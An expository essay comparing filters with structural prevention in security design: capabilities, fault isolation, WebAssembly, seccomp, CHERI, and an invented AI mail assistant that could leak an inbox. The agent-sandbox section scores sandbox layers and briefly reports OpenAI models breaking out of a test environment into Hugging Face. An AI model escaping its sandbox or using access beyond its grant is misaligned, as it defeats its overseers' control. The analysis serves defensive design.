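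Authority depends on how programs behave, so nobody can calculate it exactly in general. Miller offers two safe overestimates. Each is a set of pairs, in which the first member can affect the second:

EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

EA is the authority that programs will actually have. TA is the estimate from the arrows alone, which assumes that every object might do anything its capabilities allow. BA is a smaller set because it also accounts for how certain trusted objects behave. If the pair (assistant, outsider) is missing from either TA or BA, it must also be missing from EA. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of these ideas.

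These estimates give a precise meaning to the claim that a path is missing, and they unexpectedly group version C of the mail assistant with version A rather than version B. Version B has no arrows that lead to the mail-sending service, so the pair (assistant, outsider) is missing even from TA. Version C has an arrow to a small sending function, which has an arrow to the general mail service. TA includes the pair because the function could in principle write to anyone, and excluding it requires knowing that the function's code always uses the owner's address. Version A's graph has the same shape, with a filter in place of the sending function. The obvious difference between A and C is that the sending function has a much easier task than the filter.

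A defender could reply that the sending function is part of the platform, the underlying system whose rules every program must obey. C then has a single arrow, to a service called "mail to owner", and no path to outsiders. Miller himself says that permission depends on where one draws this boundary, while authority does not. But if the boundary's placement determines whether the path is missing, the difference in kind depends partly on how one describes the system.

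### The checks that remain

Critics can also object that a kernel checks a capability whenever a program uses it. Hardy wrote that "no authority checking mechanisms are executed" in his solution, but in the code Heiser shows his students, the system tests whether the capability allows the requested kind of access. If a program tries to write through a read-only capability, the system checks the attempt and refuses it, as a filter would.

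Defenders answer partly that the check does a different job. With an access control list, the system looks up the requester's identity, and relying on the compiler's identity caused the error at Tymshare. A capability check examines only the capability. Miller's model also avoids the read-only case by treating a read-only file as a separate object that responds only to read requests. Rajani and colleagues note that in languages built on object capabilities, using a reference may involve no check at all. The objection disproves Hardy's remark as a general statement about capability systems, but his main point still holds, because a capability check would not have let the user use the compiler's right to BILL just by naming the file.

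Revocation, the withdrawal of access that someone has already granted, causes more trouble. In the basic model, Alice cannot take back a capability once Bob has it. She has to plan ahead and give Bob access to a *forwarder*, an object that passes messages on to Carol. Miller and colleagues describe a pair of objects, F and R:

```
Before revocation:  Bob -> F -> R -> Carol
After revocation:   Bob -> F -> R
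```

Bob uses F as if it were Carol. Alice keeps a capability for R, and when she tells R to stop, R drops its pointer to Carol. Bob still has F, but this version removes the path from F to Carol.

Miller's thesis also contains a version in which the forwarder keeps its arrow to Carol after Alice revokes access. This forwarder has a variable called "enabled", which it tests whenever a message arrives. If the variable is true, the forwarder passes the message to Carol, and if it is false, Bob gets an error. Alice revokes access by setting the variable to false. This forwarder is plainly a filter, yet Bob's messages fail after revocation in both versions. The objection succeeds here, and Miller doesn't dispute it. He regards it as a strength of capability systems that ordinary programmers can write such objects, including forwarders that pass on only certain kinds of message.

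His defence is that fewer people have to trust the filter. Everyone on a computer relies on its kernel, but only Alice relies on her forwarder, and a faulty forwarder can do no more damage than its few capabilities allow. Bob also has no path around the forwarder in the graph, unless Carol hands out a direct reference to herself. If Alice can't rule that out, she can use what Miller calls a membrane, which puts a forwarder around every capability that passes between Bob and Carol in either direction. One drawback is that a security officer who asks for a list of everyone with permission to use Carol will not find Bob on it.

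Some designs depend more on forwarders for revocation than others. Heiser calls revocation easy in systems where the kernel keeps every program's list of capabilities, and hard in those where programs can copy capabilities like data. In both cases, the objection does not affect a program that never received access, such as version B of the mail assistant.

### Misusing a legitimate capability

The strongest objection is that a program can misuse a capability it is supposed to have. Version A of the mail assistant holds a capability to send mail to anyone, and nothing in the graph stops it from sending the inbox to a stranger. Defenders would advise the owner to give it a narrower capability, such as C's sending function. This works if the assistant only needs to write to its owner. But if its job is to answer letters from strangers, no arrangement of the graph's arrows can allow the replies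 it should send and block the ones it shouldn't.

Capabilities don't even prevent every confused deputy attack. Rajani and colleagues distinguish attacks in which the attacker chooses the resource from those in which the deputy already has a capability for the resource and the attacker influences what it writes there. Capabilities prevent the first kind, which includes the Tymshare case, where the user chose the file. They don't prevent the second kind, such as when a web server with legitimate access to a database copies something harmful into it from a visitor. Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities prevent both kinds if trusted programs never hold references to the things an attacker would want to change, but they consider this condition too strict for almost any practical use. Even Hardy's repaired compiler might not meet the condition, because it has to hold a capability for the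 statistics file. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) accepts that capabilities solve the confused deputy problem for a single request, but notes that a program in a longer chain of requests may hold rights from several unrelated sources at once.

Miller and colleagues concede that no security model can stop people from writing bad programs, and that a deputy that tries every key it has until one works can still be confused. They claim that joining names to rights eliminates the common case, where someone designates a resource they have no right to use. That claim holds, but it is narrower than the claim that structure succeeds wherever filters fail.

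Rajani and colleagues found a filter that does better than capabilities. They changed their access control rules to label each value according to the least trusted source that had influenced it, including influence through the program's choices between branches. The system then blocked trusted code from writing a value with a low-trust label to a protected location, unless the programmer had explicitly marked that code as intended to act for others. With that exception, these rules prevented every confused deputy attack in the language, without the strict condition that capabilities needed. Like the capability rules, they also halted some harmless programs. The original permission check failed because it lacked information about where a request had come from, and a filter that tracks this can catch attacks that capabilities miss.

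## The view that the difference is one of degree

A filter with enough information can stop attacks that capabilities miss, so the label "filter" is a poor guide to how well a mechanism works. Engineers who think the difference is one of degree instead ask when somebody decides what to forbid, how simple that decision is, how much has to work correctly, who can change the restriction, and what happens when it fails. Structural prevention usually does well on all five, but some filters do too.

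### Five dimensions

Timing matters because people building a system can decide slowly and review one another's work, whereas a filter has to decide in the moment. The filter does have more information, since it can see what the program has done so far. Simplicity matters because comparing two addresses leaves less room for error than judging what a paragraph means. The parts that have to work correctly make up the trusted computing base, which Anderson wanted small enough to check completely. How firm a restriction is also depends on which people and programs can change it. A mistake can let a forbidden action through or block a harmless one, and people may or may not notice it. Saltzer and Schroeder based their case for default denial on these differences.

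The table scores the three mail assistants from 1 to 3, where 3 means the least can go wrong. Version A has a filter on outgoing messages, version C can write only to its owner, and version B has no send function or network access.

| | Version A | Version C | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When somebody decides** | At every message (1) | When the developers write the sending function (3) | When the developers leave sending out (3) |
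| **How simple the decision is** | Does this text reveal the inbox? (1) | Always use one address (2) | No mail and no network (3) |
| **What has to work** | Filter, mail software, kernel (1) | Sending function, mail software, kernel (2) | Kernel and sandbox (3) |
| **Who can change it** | Whoever maintains the filter's rules (1) | The developers, or anyone who can edit the stored address (2) | The developers, who would have to add a send function and a connection (3) |
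| **How it fails** | A stranger gets a message and nobody notices (1) | The wrong person gets every summary, and the owner notices that they have stopped (2) | The assistant reaches the network but still has no send function (3) |

The scores are rough, and adding them up would mean little because the dimensions have no common unit. The scores also leave out usefulness, and B scores well partly because it does less.

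Scoring does help with cases that are hard to classify. If A's filter allows only the owner's address, its decision becomes as simple as C's, and it no longer matters much whether C is a filter or a structure. If C's address is in a file that the assistant can edit, C's score for who can change it drops to 1, and its other merits don't make up for that.

### Inherently safer design

Chemical engineers have ranked safety measures in a similar way for decades. Trevor Kletz, of the chemical company ICI, set out the idea in 1978 with the slogan "what you don't have, can't leak". In *Inherently Safer Plants*, Kletz describes the usual procedure as finding the hazards in a design and adding equipment to control them. An *inherently safer* design instead avoids the hazard by using less of a dangerous material, replacing it with a safer one, using it in a milder form, or leaving out the dangerous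 equipment or operation.

Kletz takes fire as an example. A water spray is an *active* measure, because someone or something has to turn it on, and even then the valves may not open. Fire insulation is *passive*, because it works without being turned on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and not put it back. If the plant uses a material that doesn't burn, it needs neither.

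Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, adds *procedural* measures, which depend on people following rules, and applies the scheme to a lawn mower. Replacing the blade with a string trimmer removes the hazard. The deck over the blade is passive protection, a switch that disengages the blade when the operator lets go is active, and telling the operator to wear steel-toed shoes is procedural. Hendershot says reliability usually, but not always, declines in that order. Structural prevention resembles the string trimmer. A filter most resembles the switch, because both detect a condition and respond to it.

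Workplace safety has a similar ranking, the *hierarchy of controls*. The CDC, the American public health agency, puts elimination of the hazard first in its *Hierarchy of Controls*, followed by substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment. The agency considers the first three more effective because they work "without significant human interaction". An older text with the same title adds that elimination and substitution may be inexpensive and simple while a process is being designed, but may require major changes to equipment and procedures once it is running.

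The history of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical used to make pesticides, shows several of these levels in practice. In 1984 it escaped from a plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant produced it in one step and used it in another, so storing it was convenient but not essential. According to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*, if the plant had used the chemical as soon as it was made, a burst pipe could have released only a few kilograms, whereas a leaking tank could release a hundred tons.

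A plant in Institute, West Virginia, also kept a stock of methyl isocyanate. In August 2008 a runaway reaction there burst a waste-treatment vessel and killed two people. The explosion was within 80 feet of a tank that could hold 37,000 pounds of the chemical, according to ISHN's *CSB seeks comment on National Academy of Sciences study* (2010). Murphy and Ackroyd's *Flixborough 50 Years On* says the plant's risk assessment had covered a nearby explosion. The tank therefore had a shield against flying debris and water cannons to keep it cool in a fire, and it survived. But investigators found that debris could still have hit a pipe and released the chemical, according to Safety+Health's *Report examines methyl isocyanate risk*. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) says that a year after the explosion the owner, Bayer CropScience,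 announced it would cut its storage of methyl isocyanate by 80% and end aboveground storage.

These measures fit well on a scale. The water cannons work only if they start, the shield protects only what is behind it, and a smaller stock limits the damage however the leak begins. Many stock sizes are possible between a full tank and no tank. The boundaries between the categories are also unclear. Murphy and Ackroyd credit the shield and the cannons to inherent safety, while by Kletz's definitions the shield is passive and the cannons are active.

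The comparison with computers is imperfect, because a small chemical leak does less harm than a large one, while a single message can reveal an entire secret. Kletz's slogan still applies to data. A mail assistant that receives only the last day's messages can't reveal older ones, even if its filter is poor.

### Memory-safe languages

*Secure by design* is the software industry's name for a similar approach, in which developers try to rule out a whole class of errors rather than find each one. Google has published several years of figures on one such class, memory-safety errors, in its Android phone software. These errors let a program read or write memory that it shouldn't, such as by writing past the end of the space reserved for an image. The older languages C and C++ largely leave programmers to avoid them. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of them, partly by rejecting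 faulty code before it runs and partly by adding checks that operate while the program runs.

The Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019 and left most of the old code in place. Reported memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 a year in 2019 to 85 in 2022, according to Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022). Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) projected 36 for 2024, based on the 27 reported by September. Memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 76% of all Android vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025) reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. That is still the latest annual figure, and BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade* cites the 2025 update in its account of the Rust code Google added to the phone's modem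 in April 2026.

The fall is surprising at first, because in 2024 most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages. Google's explanation is that vulnerabilities have a half-life, as people gradually find and fix them. If a vulnerability lasts λ years on average, the fraction left after t years is

e^(−t/λ)

In a simulation based on projects like Android, Google set λ, the average lifetime of a vulnerability, at 2.5 years. After five years, the fraction of vulnerabilities left is e^(−2), or about one in seven. Code therefore gets safer as it ages, and most of the danger is in new code, for which Google changed the programming language.

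The timing alone does not prove that the new languages caused the fall, as Google cautioned in 2022, and there is no version of Android without Rust from the same years to compare. Google was also making its old code safer during those years, which it suggests may be why the results were better than the simulation predicted.

The share is a weaker measure than the count, because it also changes when other kinds of vulnerability become more or less common. Android's monthly updates fixed 25 vulnerabilities in October 2026 and over 200 in November (Arghire, 2026, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*; *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). Five memory-safety errors would be 20% of October's total but less than 2.5% of November's. If Google's counts and shares cover the same reports, other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 in 2019 to about 114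 in 2024. That rise alone would have lowered the share, but the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell by more than four-fifths.

A direct comparison of the languages is better evidence than the trend. Vander Stoep counts one potential memory-safety vulnerability in roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, against about 1,000 per million in Android's historical C and C++ code. A rate based on one case is unreliable, and people have had less time to find errors in the Rust code because it is newer. But even if the true rate for Rust were a hundred times higher, it would be only a fiftieth of the rate for C and C++. The figures are strong evidence that memory-safe languages prevent these errors, though they don't show how much of the overall decline those languages caused.

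The one Rust vulnerability also fits the view that the difference is one of degree. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do some things that the language otherwise forbids, and the error was in one of these blocks. Android's memory allocator, which hands out memory to programs, had put guard pages around the affected memory, so the error caused a crash instead of silent corruption and could not be exploited. Google fixed it before release. The run-time mechanism had made up for a gap in the structural one. Using Rust can also make a run-time mechanism unnecessary. Google removed the sandbox around a QR code generator in Chromium, its browser project, because the generator was written in Rust, and the generator then ran 20 times faster.

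### A strength scale for agent sandboxes

AI developers use the word "sandbox" for products that differ greatly in strength. georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, which came out in March 2026, replaces the single word with scores. It divides a sandbox into seven layers: separation from the host machine, limits on resources such as memory, access to files, access to the network, handling of credentials (passwords and keys), control over actions, and logging. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, spells out the levels:

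| Score | Enforcement | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing restricts the agent |
| 1 | Cooperative | The agent's program can ignore the restriction |
| 2 | Software | The program can't get around the restriction from inside, but an operator can reconfigure it |
| 3 | Kernel | The kernel enforces the restriction, which nobody can reverse once it is in force |
| 4 | Structural | The protected resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox |

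The scoring guide *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* gives a strength score of 1 to any restriction that the program can ignore, however sophisticated the restriction is. A separate score from 0 to 3 measures how finely the sandbox can control each layer.

According to Georgebuilds, the most common arrangement, a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, gives a false sense of security. E2B, which runs agents in small virtual machines, shows how one weak layer can undermine the others. It scores 4 for separation from the host and 4 for files, but 2 for the network and 1 for credentials, which the agent can read freely. The taxonomy counts data theft as addressed only if files, network and credentials all score at least 2, so E2B fails on credentials. If a developer adds Warden, a product that scores 2 on credentials, the pair passes, because the taxonomy takes the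 higher score on each layer. Taking the higher score assumes that neither product weakens the other.

The taxonomy is a first version awaiting community review, and nearly all its scores come from product documentation, with little hands-on testing. The TechRadar article applies it to the test environment from which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The article estimates a score of 2 for the network layer, but finds that the public accounts omit most of the information needed for a full set of scores.

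Developers tend to combine levels. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) examined harnesses, the software that connects a language model to its tools. Every project that isolated its agents in containers also had a policy engine, which checks actions against rules. Among the other projects, 23% had one. This may only mean that careful developers do both, but it suggests that they see rule checks and isolation as complements.

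On this scale, version B of the mail assistant scores 4 for the network if its sandbox has no network device, and 3 if the kernel refuses its attempts to connect. Version A's filter and version C's sending function would both score 2 for control over actions, assuming each runs outside the assistant and an operator can reconfigure it. The scale measures how hard a restriction is to get around, not how often it makes the wrong decision, so the equal scores don't reflect that A's filter has to interpret prose while C's function only fills in an address.

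### Recognising bad requests and recognising hazards

That gap leads to an objection to the whole view. If the difference were one of degree, enough small improvements should turn version A into version B, but A relies on recognising forbidden messages, which B does not need to do. Suppose A's filter misses one forbidden message in a thousand. Over a thousand independent attempts, the chance of at least one getting through is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If B's isolation holds, the chance is zero however many times the assistant tries.

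This break is real, but it lies between judging what a request means and applying a rule that needs no such judgement. Filters can do either, so the break doesn't separate them from structural prevention. If A's filter allows only the owner's address, for example, it still examines every attempt, but it doesn't have to recognise a bad message. A scale can also have a break in it. The hierarchy of controls ranks five levels and draws a line below the third, where safety begins to depend on what people do from day to day.

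Defenders of the degree view can also reply that designing out a hazard depends on recognition too, because somebody has to identify the hazard first. Hendershot describes a chemical plant where workers had followed the same procedure for more than 20 years, leaving a heated pipe full of waste after each transfer. One weekend the pipe burst in an empty building. Laboratory work showed that the waste could decompose if it contained water and became hot enough, a reaction nobody had known about. The company could remove the sources of water from its vessels, where feasible, only after that discovery.

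Removing one hazard can also introduce another that nobody has recognised. Hendershot notes that manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons in the 1930s to replace toxic or flammable refrigerants, and that people learned only later that the new chemicals could damage the environment. Version B's developers would make a similar mistake if they let the assistant write to its owner's calendar without realising that outsiders can read it. This would create a path to outsiders that their design was supposed to rule out.

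The reply is correct that both approaches depend on recognising hazards, but what has to be recognised differs. At Institute, the shield's designers had to foresee an explosion near the tank, and debris could still have hit a pipe. Designers of a plant that keeps no methyl isocyanate don't have to predict how a tank of it might fail. Similarly, developers who remove all network access have to recognise the network as a hazard, but they don't need to list the ways an assistant could disguise a message. They also make that decision once, before the assistant runs, while A's filter has to check every message, possibly while someone is trying to mislead it.

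## Mechanisms that are both filter and structure

Version C of the invented mail assistant was hard to classify. Mechanisms in actual use are often harder, because many of them refuse an action at one level of the machine and so remove it from the level above. One example is *software fault isolation*, which keeps machine code inside its own part of memory. Its inventors described one version that checks each address and another that overwrites part of it.

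### Two ways to confine a write

*Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) describes a way for large programs to run other people's extensions safely. One of its examples is POSTGRES, a database manager whose users could add their own data types, and where a faulty addition could corrupt the whole database. The usual remedy, running the extension as a separate process with its own memory, was slow. On one test machine, sending a byte to another process and back took about 205 microseconds, roughly 2,000 times as long as an ordinary procedure call. Wahbe and colleagues instead kept the extension in the same process and changed its machine code, which cut the time for a call to between 1 and 3 microseconds.

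Each extension gets one memory segment for its data and another for its code, and all the addresses in a segment begin with the same bits. Suppose addresses are 32 bits long and those in the data segment begin with the eight bits written as 2A in hexadecimal, where each digit represents four bits. The segment then covers the 16 megabytes from 2A000000 to 2AFFFFFF. Because of a bug, the extension tries to write to 7F3C1008, which belongs to another part of the program.

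*Segment matching* inserts four instructions before any write whose address the tools cannot confirm in advance. *Address sandboxing* inserts only two. Both use registers, the small storage slots inside the processor:

```
Segment matching
1. copy the address to a reserved register     7F3C1008
2. shift it right by 24 bits                   7F
3. compare the result with 2A                  not equal
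4. trap if they differ                         no write takes place

Address sandboxing
1. clear the top eight bits (AND 00FFFFFF)     003C1008
2. set them to 2A (OR 2A000000)                2A3C1008
   the write goes ahead at the new address
```

The trap hands control to an error routine outside the extension. Address sandboxing never traps at this point. It applies the same function to every address a:

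g(a) = (a AND 00FFFFFF) OR 2A000000

There are 2^32 possible values of a but only 2^24 of g(a), all in the segment. If a is already in the segment, g leaves it unchanged, so a correct extension works as before.

Segment matching is plainly a filter. Like the variant of version C that overwrites the recipient, address sandboxing changes an attempted action, so it is a filter too, even though it involves no comparison or decision. Under either mechanism, if one treats the extension and the inserted instructions as a single program, that program has no execution path to a write outside the segment.

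The two techniques produce different traces, however. Segment matching stops the faulty extension, while address sandboxing lets it overwrite some of its own data at 2A3C1008 and continue, perhaps to a wrong answer. Both outcomes comply with a policy that forbids writing outside the segment, so two mechanisms can enforce the same policy without being trace-equivalent.

### What the two versions cost

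Wahbe and colleagues measured address sandboxing on two computers, treating all the code in each test program as untrusted. The programs took 4.3% longer on average on both machines. Individual results ranged from 13.3% longer to 4.3% shorter, and the researchers suspected that the odd results came from changes in how the code fitted into the processor's cache. In four POSTGRES queries that used extensions, sandboxing added 1.7% to 5.7% to the running time, compared with an estimated 19% to 39% for running the extensions in separate processes.

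The 4.3% average is for guarding only writes and jumps, so an extension could still read the rest of the program's memory. Guarding reads as well raised the averages to 21.8% and 17.6%.

Wahbe and colleagues acknowledge that address sandboxing gives no information about the source of a fault. Segment matching can identify the offending instruction, which helps during software development. Tan (2017), in *Principles and Implementation Techniques of Software-Based Fault Isolation*, adds that this information is also useful for assigning blame. McCamant and Morrisett, in *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture*, nevertheless prefer overwriting addresses to checking them, under the motto "Ensure, don't check". They argue that a security mechanism should suit legitimate code, which has no reason to use illegal addresses. In their earlier experiments, checking added an average of 12% more overhead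 than overwriting.

One of McCamant and Morrisett's optimisations falls between the two. They choose a data segment whose top eight bits contain a single 1, such as 20, and leave the segment that begins with 00 unused. One instruction, AND 20FFFFFF, is then enough. It turns 7F3C1008 into 203C1008, which is in the data segment, and 4F3C1008 into 003C1008, which is in the unused segment. In Tan's description, the hardware traps there. The instruction therefore either redirects an illegal write or causes the hardware to refuse it, depending on a single bit of the address. Tan calls both checking and overwriting "data guards" where the choice between them doesn't affect the rest of the design.

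### Why the code needs a verifier

An inserted guard is useless if the extension can jump past it to the write. Wahbe and colleagues make every guarded write use a reserved register that only the inserted code may change. Whenever the extension jumps, the register already holds an address in the segment, so a write that skips its guard still lands in the segment. McCamant and Morrisett worked on x86 processors, where instructions vary in length and registers are scarcer. They pad the code into 16-byte blocks and allow jumps only to the start of a block, so a write never runs without its guard.

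Neither arrangement helps if the tool that inserts the guards misses a write, or if the author of the code never used the tool. A browser that downloads machine code cannot rely on the author's compiler, so it needs a *verifier*, which examines the finished code just before it runs and rejects whatever it cannot show to be safe. The verifier must never accept a dangerous program, but it may reject some harmless ones, since no procedure can decide for every program whether it is safe.

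McCamant and Morrisett describe two earlier systems that relied on the compiler, rather than a verifier, to keep a program's temporary storage in the right place. A program could make both systems allow a write outside the segment. With a verifier, McCamant and Morrisett have to trust on the order of a thousand lines of code instead of tools with hundreds of thousands.

The verifier in Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI), a recent system for ARM processors, only checks that every machine instruction in a program is on an allowlist. The permitted instructions can appear in any order. A reserved register holds the start address of the program's 4-gigabyte sandbox, and no permitted instruction can alter that register.

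In *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025) used a computer to prove that LFI's allowlist of instructions is safe. For each permitted instruction, they checked that if the reserved registers hold suitable values beforehand, no read or write outside the sandbox succeeds, and afterwards either the program has stopped or the registers still hold suitable values. If the registers start with suitable values, they therefore have them at every later step until the program stops. An ARM instruction has 32 bits, so there are 2^32 candidates. Checking all the permitted ones took about 20 hours on a 160-core machine for each of LFI's two variants. They found no bugs after clarifying some details missing from the written specification. Earlier versions of the allowlist contained errors because some instructions on it could change registers in ways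 the developers had not expected.

Like a type checker, the verifier checks code before it runs, so it does not filter the extension's actions. But the browser is already running when the code arrives, and loading that code is an action the verifier can allow or refuse. The check therefore filters what the browser loads, and it is also why the loaded code cannot escape its sandbox.

Even this proof that the path is missing depends on blocking some accesses at run time. A program that passes the verifier may still try to read just outside its sandbox. This fails because LFI's runtime, the trusted software that manages the sandboxes, leaves the surrounding memory unmapped, and the hardware traps any access to it. The proof assumes that the runtime does this correctly, but the runtime has not been verified.

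In other cases LFI has no separate guard. Yedidia (2024), in *Lightweight Fault Isolation*, uses a form of the ARM read instruction that adds the lower 32 bits of one register to the sandbox's start address in another. Because the instruction does not use the first register's upper bits, it cannot produce an address outside the sandbox, and it runs as fast as an ordinary read. LFI averages 6% to 7% overhead on the test programs it supports when it guards reads, writes and jumps, and about 1% when it leaves reads unguarded.

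Confining an extension's memory access doesn't limit what it can ask the rest of the system to do. Wahbe and colleagues convert each direct system call in an extension into a request to trusted code, which decides whether the call is safe. LFI's verifier rejects any program that contains a system-call instruction, so a program has to ask the runtime to open a file, and the runtime can refuse access to certain directories. In Saltzer and Schroeder's comparison, memory confinement is the wall around the extension, and the trusted code that checks its requests is the guard at the door.

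Software fault isolation is still used. *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (2025) examines its role in V8, Google's JavaScript engine, where it forms the "heap sandbox".

### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a code format that browsers and cloud services use to run programs in a sandbox. Developers compile a program into WebAssembly, and an *engine* on the receiving machine translates it into machine code. Before the program runs, the engine *validates* it by checking that the code follows WebAssembly's type rules. While the program runs, the engine must keep every read and write inside the program's *linear memory*, a single block of bytes.

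*Cage* (2024) describes two ways to enforce the limits of that block. The engine can insert a bounds check before each access, or it can place an inaccessible *guard region* after the block and let the hardware trap any access there.

Narayan, Garfinkel and colleagues explain in *Segue & ColorGuard* why a guard region can be enough. A WebAssembly read takes two unsigned 32-bit numbers, and the engine adds both to the start address of the linear memory. The two numbers sum to less than 2^33, so the resulting address is always less than 8 gigabytes past the start. The engine reserves that whole range, uses at most the first 4 gigabytes as linear memory, and leaves the rest unmapped as the guard region. If the program tries to read from the guard region, the hardware blocks the read. No read can specify an address beyond the 8 gigabytes, where the memory of other programs might be.

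Bounds checks slow programs down, so production engines generally use guard regions, which take up a lot of address space. A typical Intel processor gives each process 2^47 bytes, enough for 16,384 sandboxes of 2^33 bytes each. Narayan and colleagues report that cloud services were already running into this limit.

The guard region works only because the program's addresses are 32 bits long. A 64-bit address could point past any region that an engine could practically reserve, so engines that run 64-bit WebAssembly typically go back to explicit checks, according to *Cage*. Moving a program from 32-bit to 64-bit memory can therefore mean that the engine has to refuse an address the program previously could not express, even though the program's rights have not changed. The engine cannot silently redirect out-of-bounds accesses instead, as address sandboxing does, because WebAssembly's specification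 requires them to trap.

The format also leaves out some things that machine code can do. *Securing Stack Smashing Protection in WebAssembly Applications* (2024) explains that an engine stores return addresses, which tell the processor where to continue after a function ends, outside linear memory, so a program cannot overwrite them by writing to its own memory. When a program calls a function indirectly, it supplies a position in a table instead of an address, and the engine checks that the function there has the expected *signature*, meaning the types of its inputs and outputs. A corrupted position can still select the wrong function if its signature matches.

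WebAssembly code also starts with no ambient access to its surroundings, as *WADE* (2026) notes, so it can open a file or a connection only through functions that the host program supplies. This restriction protects the host from the program but does little to protect the program from its own bugs. Every byte of linear memory is readable and writable, so a bug can corrupt the program's data without being blocked.

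They also depend on the compiler. Yedidia points out that high-performance engines use LLVM, a compiler system with more than 2 million lines of code and hundreds of known translation bugs. If such a bug affects one of the engine's protections, the machine code may contain a path that the WebAssembly code did not. By contrast, the core of LFI's verifier is 300 lines long, though the verifier relies on a larger disassembler to decode instructions.

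### Seccomp and Capsicum

Seccomp, a Linux feature, restricts the system calls a program can make. In the original 2005 version, a program that turned it on could then make only four calls: to read, write, exit and return from handling a signal. If the program made any other call, the kernel killed it. The program could keep using files it had already opened, but it could not open another file or start a network connection.

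This mode is a filter because it checks each system call against an allowlist at run time. But the list is fixed, the program cannot switch the restriction off, and a forbidden call ends the program, so someone writing code for this mode can reasonably think of Linux as having only four system calls.

Since 2012, developers have also been able to write their own seccomp rules. They supply a short program, which the kernel checks in advance and then runs at every system call. The program receives the call's number and arguments, and its result determines whether the kernel allows the call, returns an error or kills the process. The restricted process cannot remove these rules and can add more only to tighten the restrictions. Any process it starts inherits the rules.

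The seccomp rules that the developers wrote therefore determine what a program can no longer do. If they forbid every call that opens a file, the program can't open any. Forbidding one particular file is much harder, because the program passes the kernel a pointer to the file's name, and seccomp rules can check the pointer but not the name it points to. If the rules allow the call, the kernel's ordinary permission checks determine which files the program can open.

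*Capsicum*, which researchers at the University of Cambridge and Google developed for the FreeBSD operating system, restricts which names a program can use as well as which system calls it can make. When a program enters "capability mode", it can no longer use global names such as full file paths, process numbers and network addresses. It keeps the file descriptors it already holds, each of which can carry its own limits, such as permission to read but not write. With a descriptor for a directory, it can open files inside that directory by name, but not files outside it. Neither the program nor any process it starts can ever leave capability mode.

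A mail assistant in this mode, with descriptors only for the inbox and the screen, is in much the same position as version B. It has no descriptor that leads to a mail service, and it can no longer use an address to reach one. Another program could still pass it a suitable descriptor, just as Alice introduces Bob to Carol. The protection also depends on how broad the descriptors are. If Hardy's compiler had a descriptor with write access to the whole SYSX directory, a user might again be able to direct the debugging output to the billing file.

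The kernel enforces capability mode with checks. A program in this mode can still make the system call that opens a file by its full path, but the kernel checks the mode and returns an error. Capability designers can fairly call this structure, because the path no longer refers to anything the program can use, but a kernel developer can also call it a filter, because a specific line of code refuses the request.

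### CHERI

CHERI, a project of SRI International and the University of Cambridge, builds capabilities into the processor. An ordinary pointer is a number that the processor treats as an address. A CHERI pointer also contains the limits of the memory it covers and a set of permissions, and the hardware attaches a one-bit tag that marks the pointer as valid. Whenever a program uses the pointer to read, write or jump, the processor checks the limits, permissions and tag, and traps if any check fails.

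Suppose a program receives a pointer that lets it use the 64 bytes of memory at addresses 1000 to 1063. It can add 64 to the pointer, but the processor will trap if it then tries to write to address 1064. CHERI acts as a filter here because the program can attempt the forbidden write and the hardware blocks it.

The program cannot widen the pointer's limits, though. CHERI's instructions can only narrow them, and if the program writes ordinary data over a stored pointer, the hardware clears the tag. The number 1064 by itself also cannot be used as a pointer, because it has no tag. Capability designers regard this unforgeability as structural, but CHERI achieves it with a check on every use of a pointer.

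Those checks can't correct a mistake in the original grant. If the software that hands out memory sets the limits at 128 bytes instead of 64, the processor will allow writes to all 128.

### A refusal below, a missing path above

Whether these mechanisms count as filter or structure depends on which layer of the system one describes. Parnas and Siewiorek (1975), in *Use of the concept of transparency*, studied what programmers lose when they must work with an abstraction of a machine instead of the machine itself. *Revisiting Parnas* (2009), a blog summary of the paper, explains that an upper layer loses "transparency" when the lower layer can do something that the upper layer cannot. Parnas and Siewiorek observed that designers often want this loss. The summary's own example is a software layer that lets programs select data from a database but not insert or delete any. The database can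 still delete records, but a program that works only through that layer cannot request a deletion.

A filter amounts to structural prevention for the layer above it if its rule is simple enough to give the right answer every time, it covers every route from that layer to the forbidden action, and nothing in that layer can switch it off. These conditions are close to Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, but the first one differs. Anderson wanted the monitor to be small enough to check, and a small monitor can still apply a rule that is hard to get right.

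| | Is the rule simple? | Does it cover every route? | Can the program switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Segment matching** | Yes, it compares a few bits | Yes, if the verifier finds every unguarded write and jump | No, because it cannot alter its own code |
| **WebAssembly guard region** | Yes, the memory is either mapped or not | Yes, if the compiler calculates addresses correctly | No |
| **Original seccomp** | Yes, it permits four calls | Yes, for new files and connections | No |
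| **Capsicum** | Mostly, though directories need care | Yes, unless another program passes it a descriptor | No |
| **CHERI** | Yes, it checks a tag, limits and permissions | Yes, for code that uses only CHERI pointers | No |
| **Version A's mail filter** | No, it has to interpret prose | Yes, if all mail passes through it | No, unless it can edit the rules |

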